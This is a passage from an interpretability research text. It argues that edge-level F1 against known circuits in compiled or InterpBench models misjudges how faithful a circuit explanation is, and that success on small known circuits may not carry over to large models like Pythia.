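A low F1 on a molecule can mean that the explainer failed or that the model does not use the annotated bonds. A compiled transformer uses the annotated edges by construction. If the annotation and the explainer are based on the same ablation, a missing or extra edge means that the explanation is wrong about the model, as it did for the graph network with hand-set weights. An F1 of 1 then means that the explanation is faithful.

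A lower F1 is still a poor guide to how faithful an explanation is. In X-Proportion under resample ablation, the correct circuit is the three-edge path.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Same output as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path without its last edge | 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 | No |
| All six edges between the four components | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | Yes |

Without the last edge, no information about the current prompt reaches the output, so this explanation cannot do the task. It still has the higher F1 because F1 counts edges separately, while a path works only if all its edges are present. Recall ranks the two explanations correctly here, but it would also give the entire network a perfect score.

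Models with known edges are also the easiest to annotate. A compiled program needs only one route for each piece of information, and InterpBench trains its networks to use only the assigned components. The Pythia results suggest that ordinary language models have many interchangeable routes, so an explainer that reliably finds the single correct circuit in a small model may return one of several in a large one. High scores on known circuits are good evidence that a method can trace a computation, but they do not show that a circuit it finds in another model is unique or complete.
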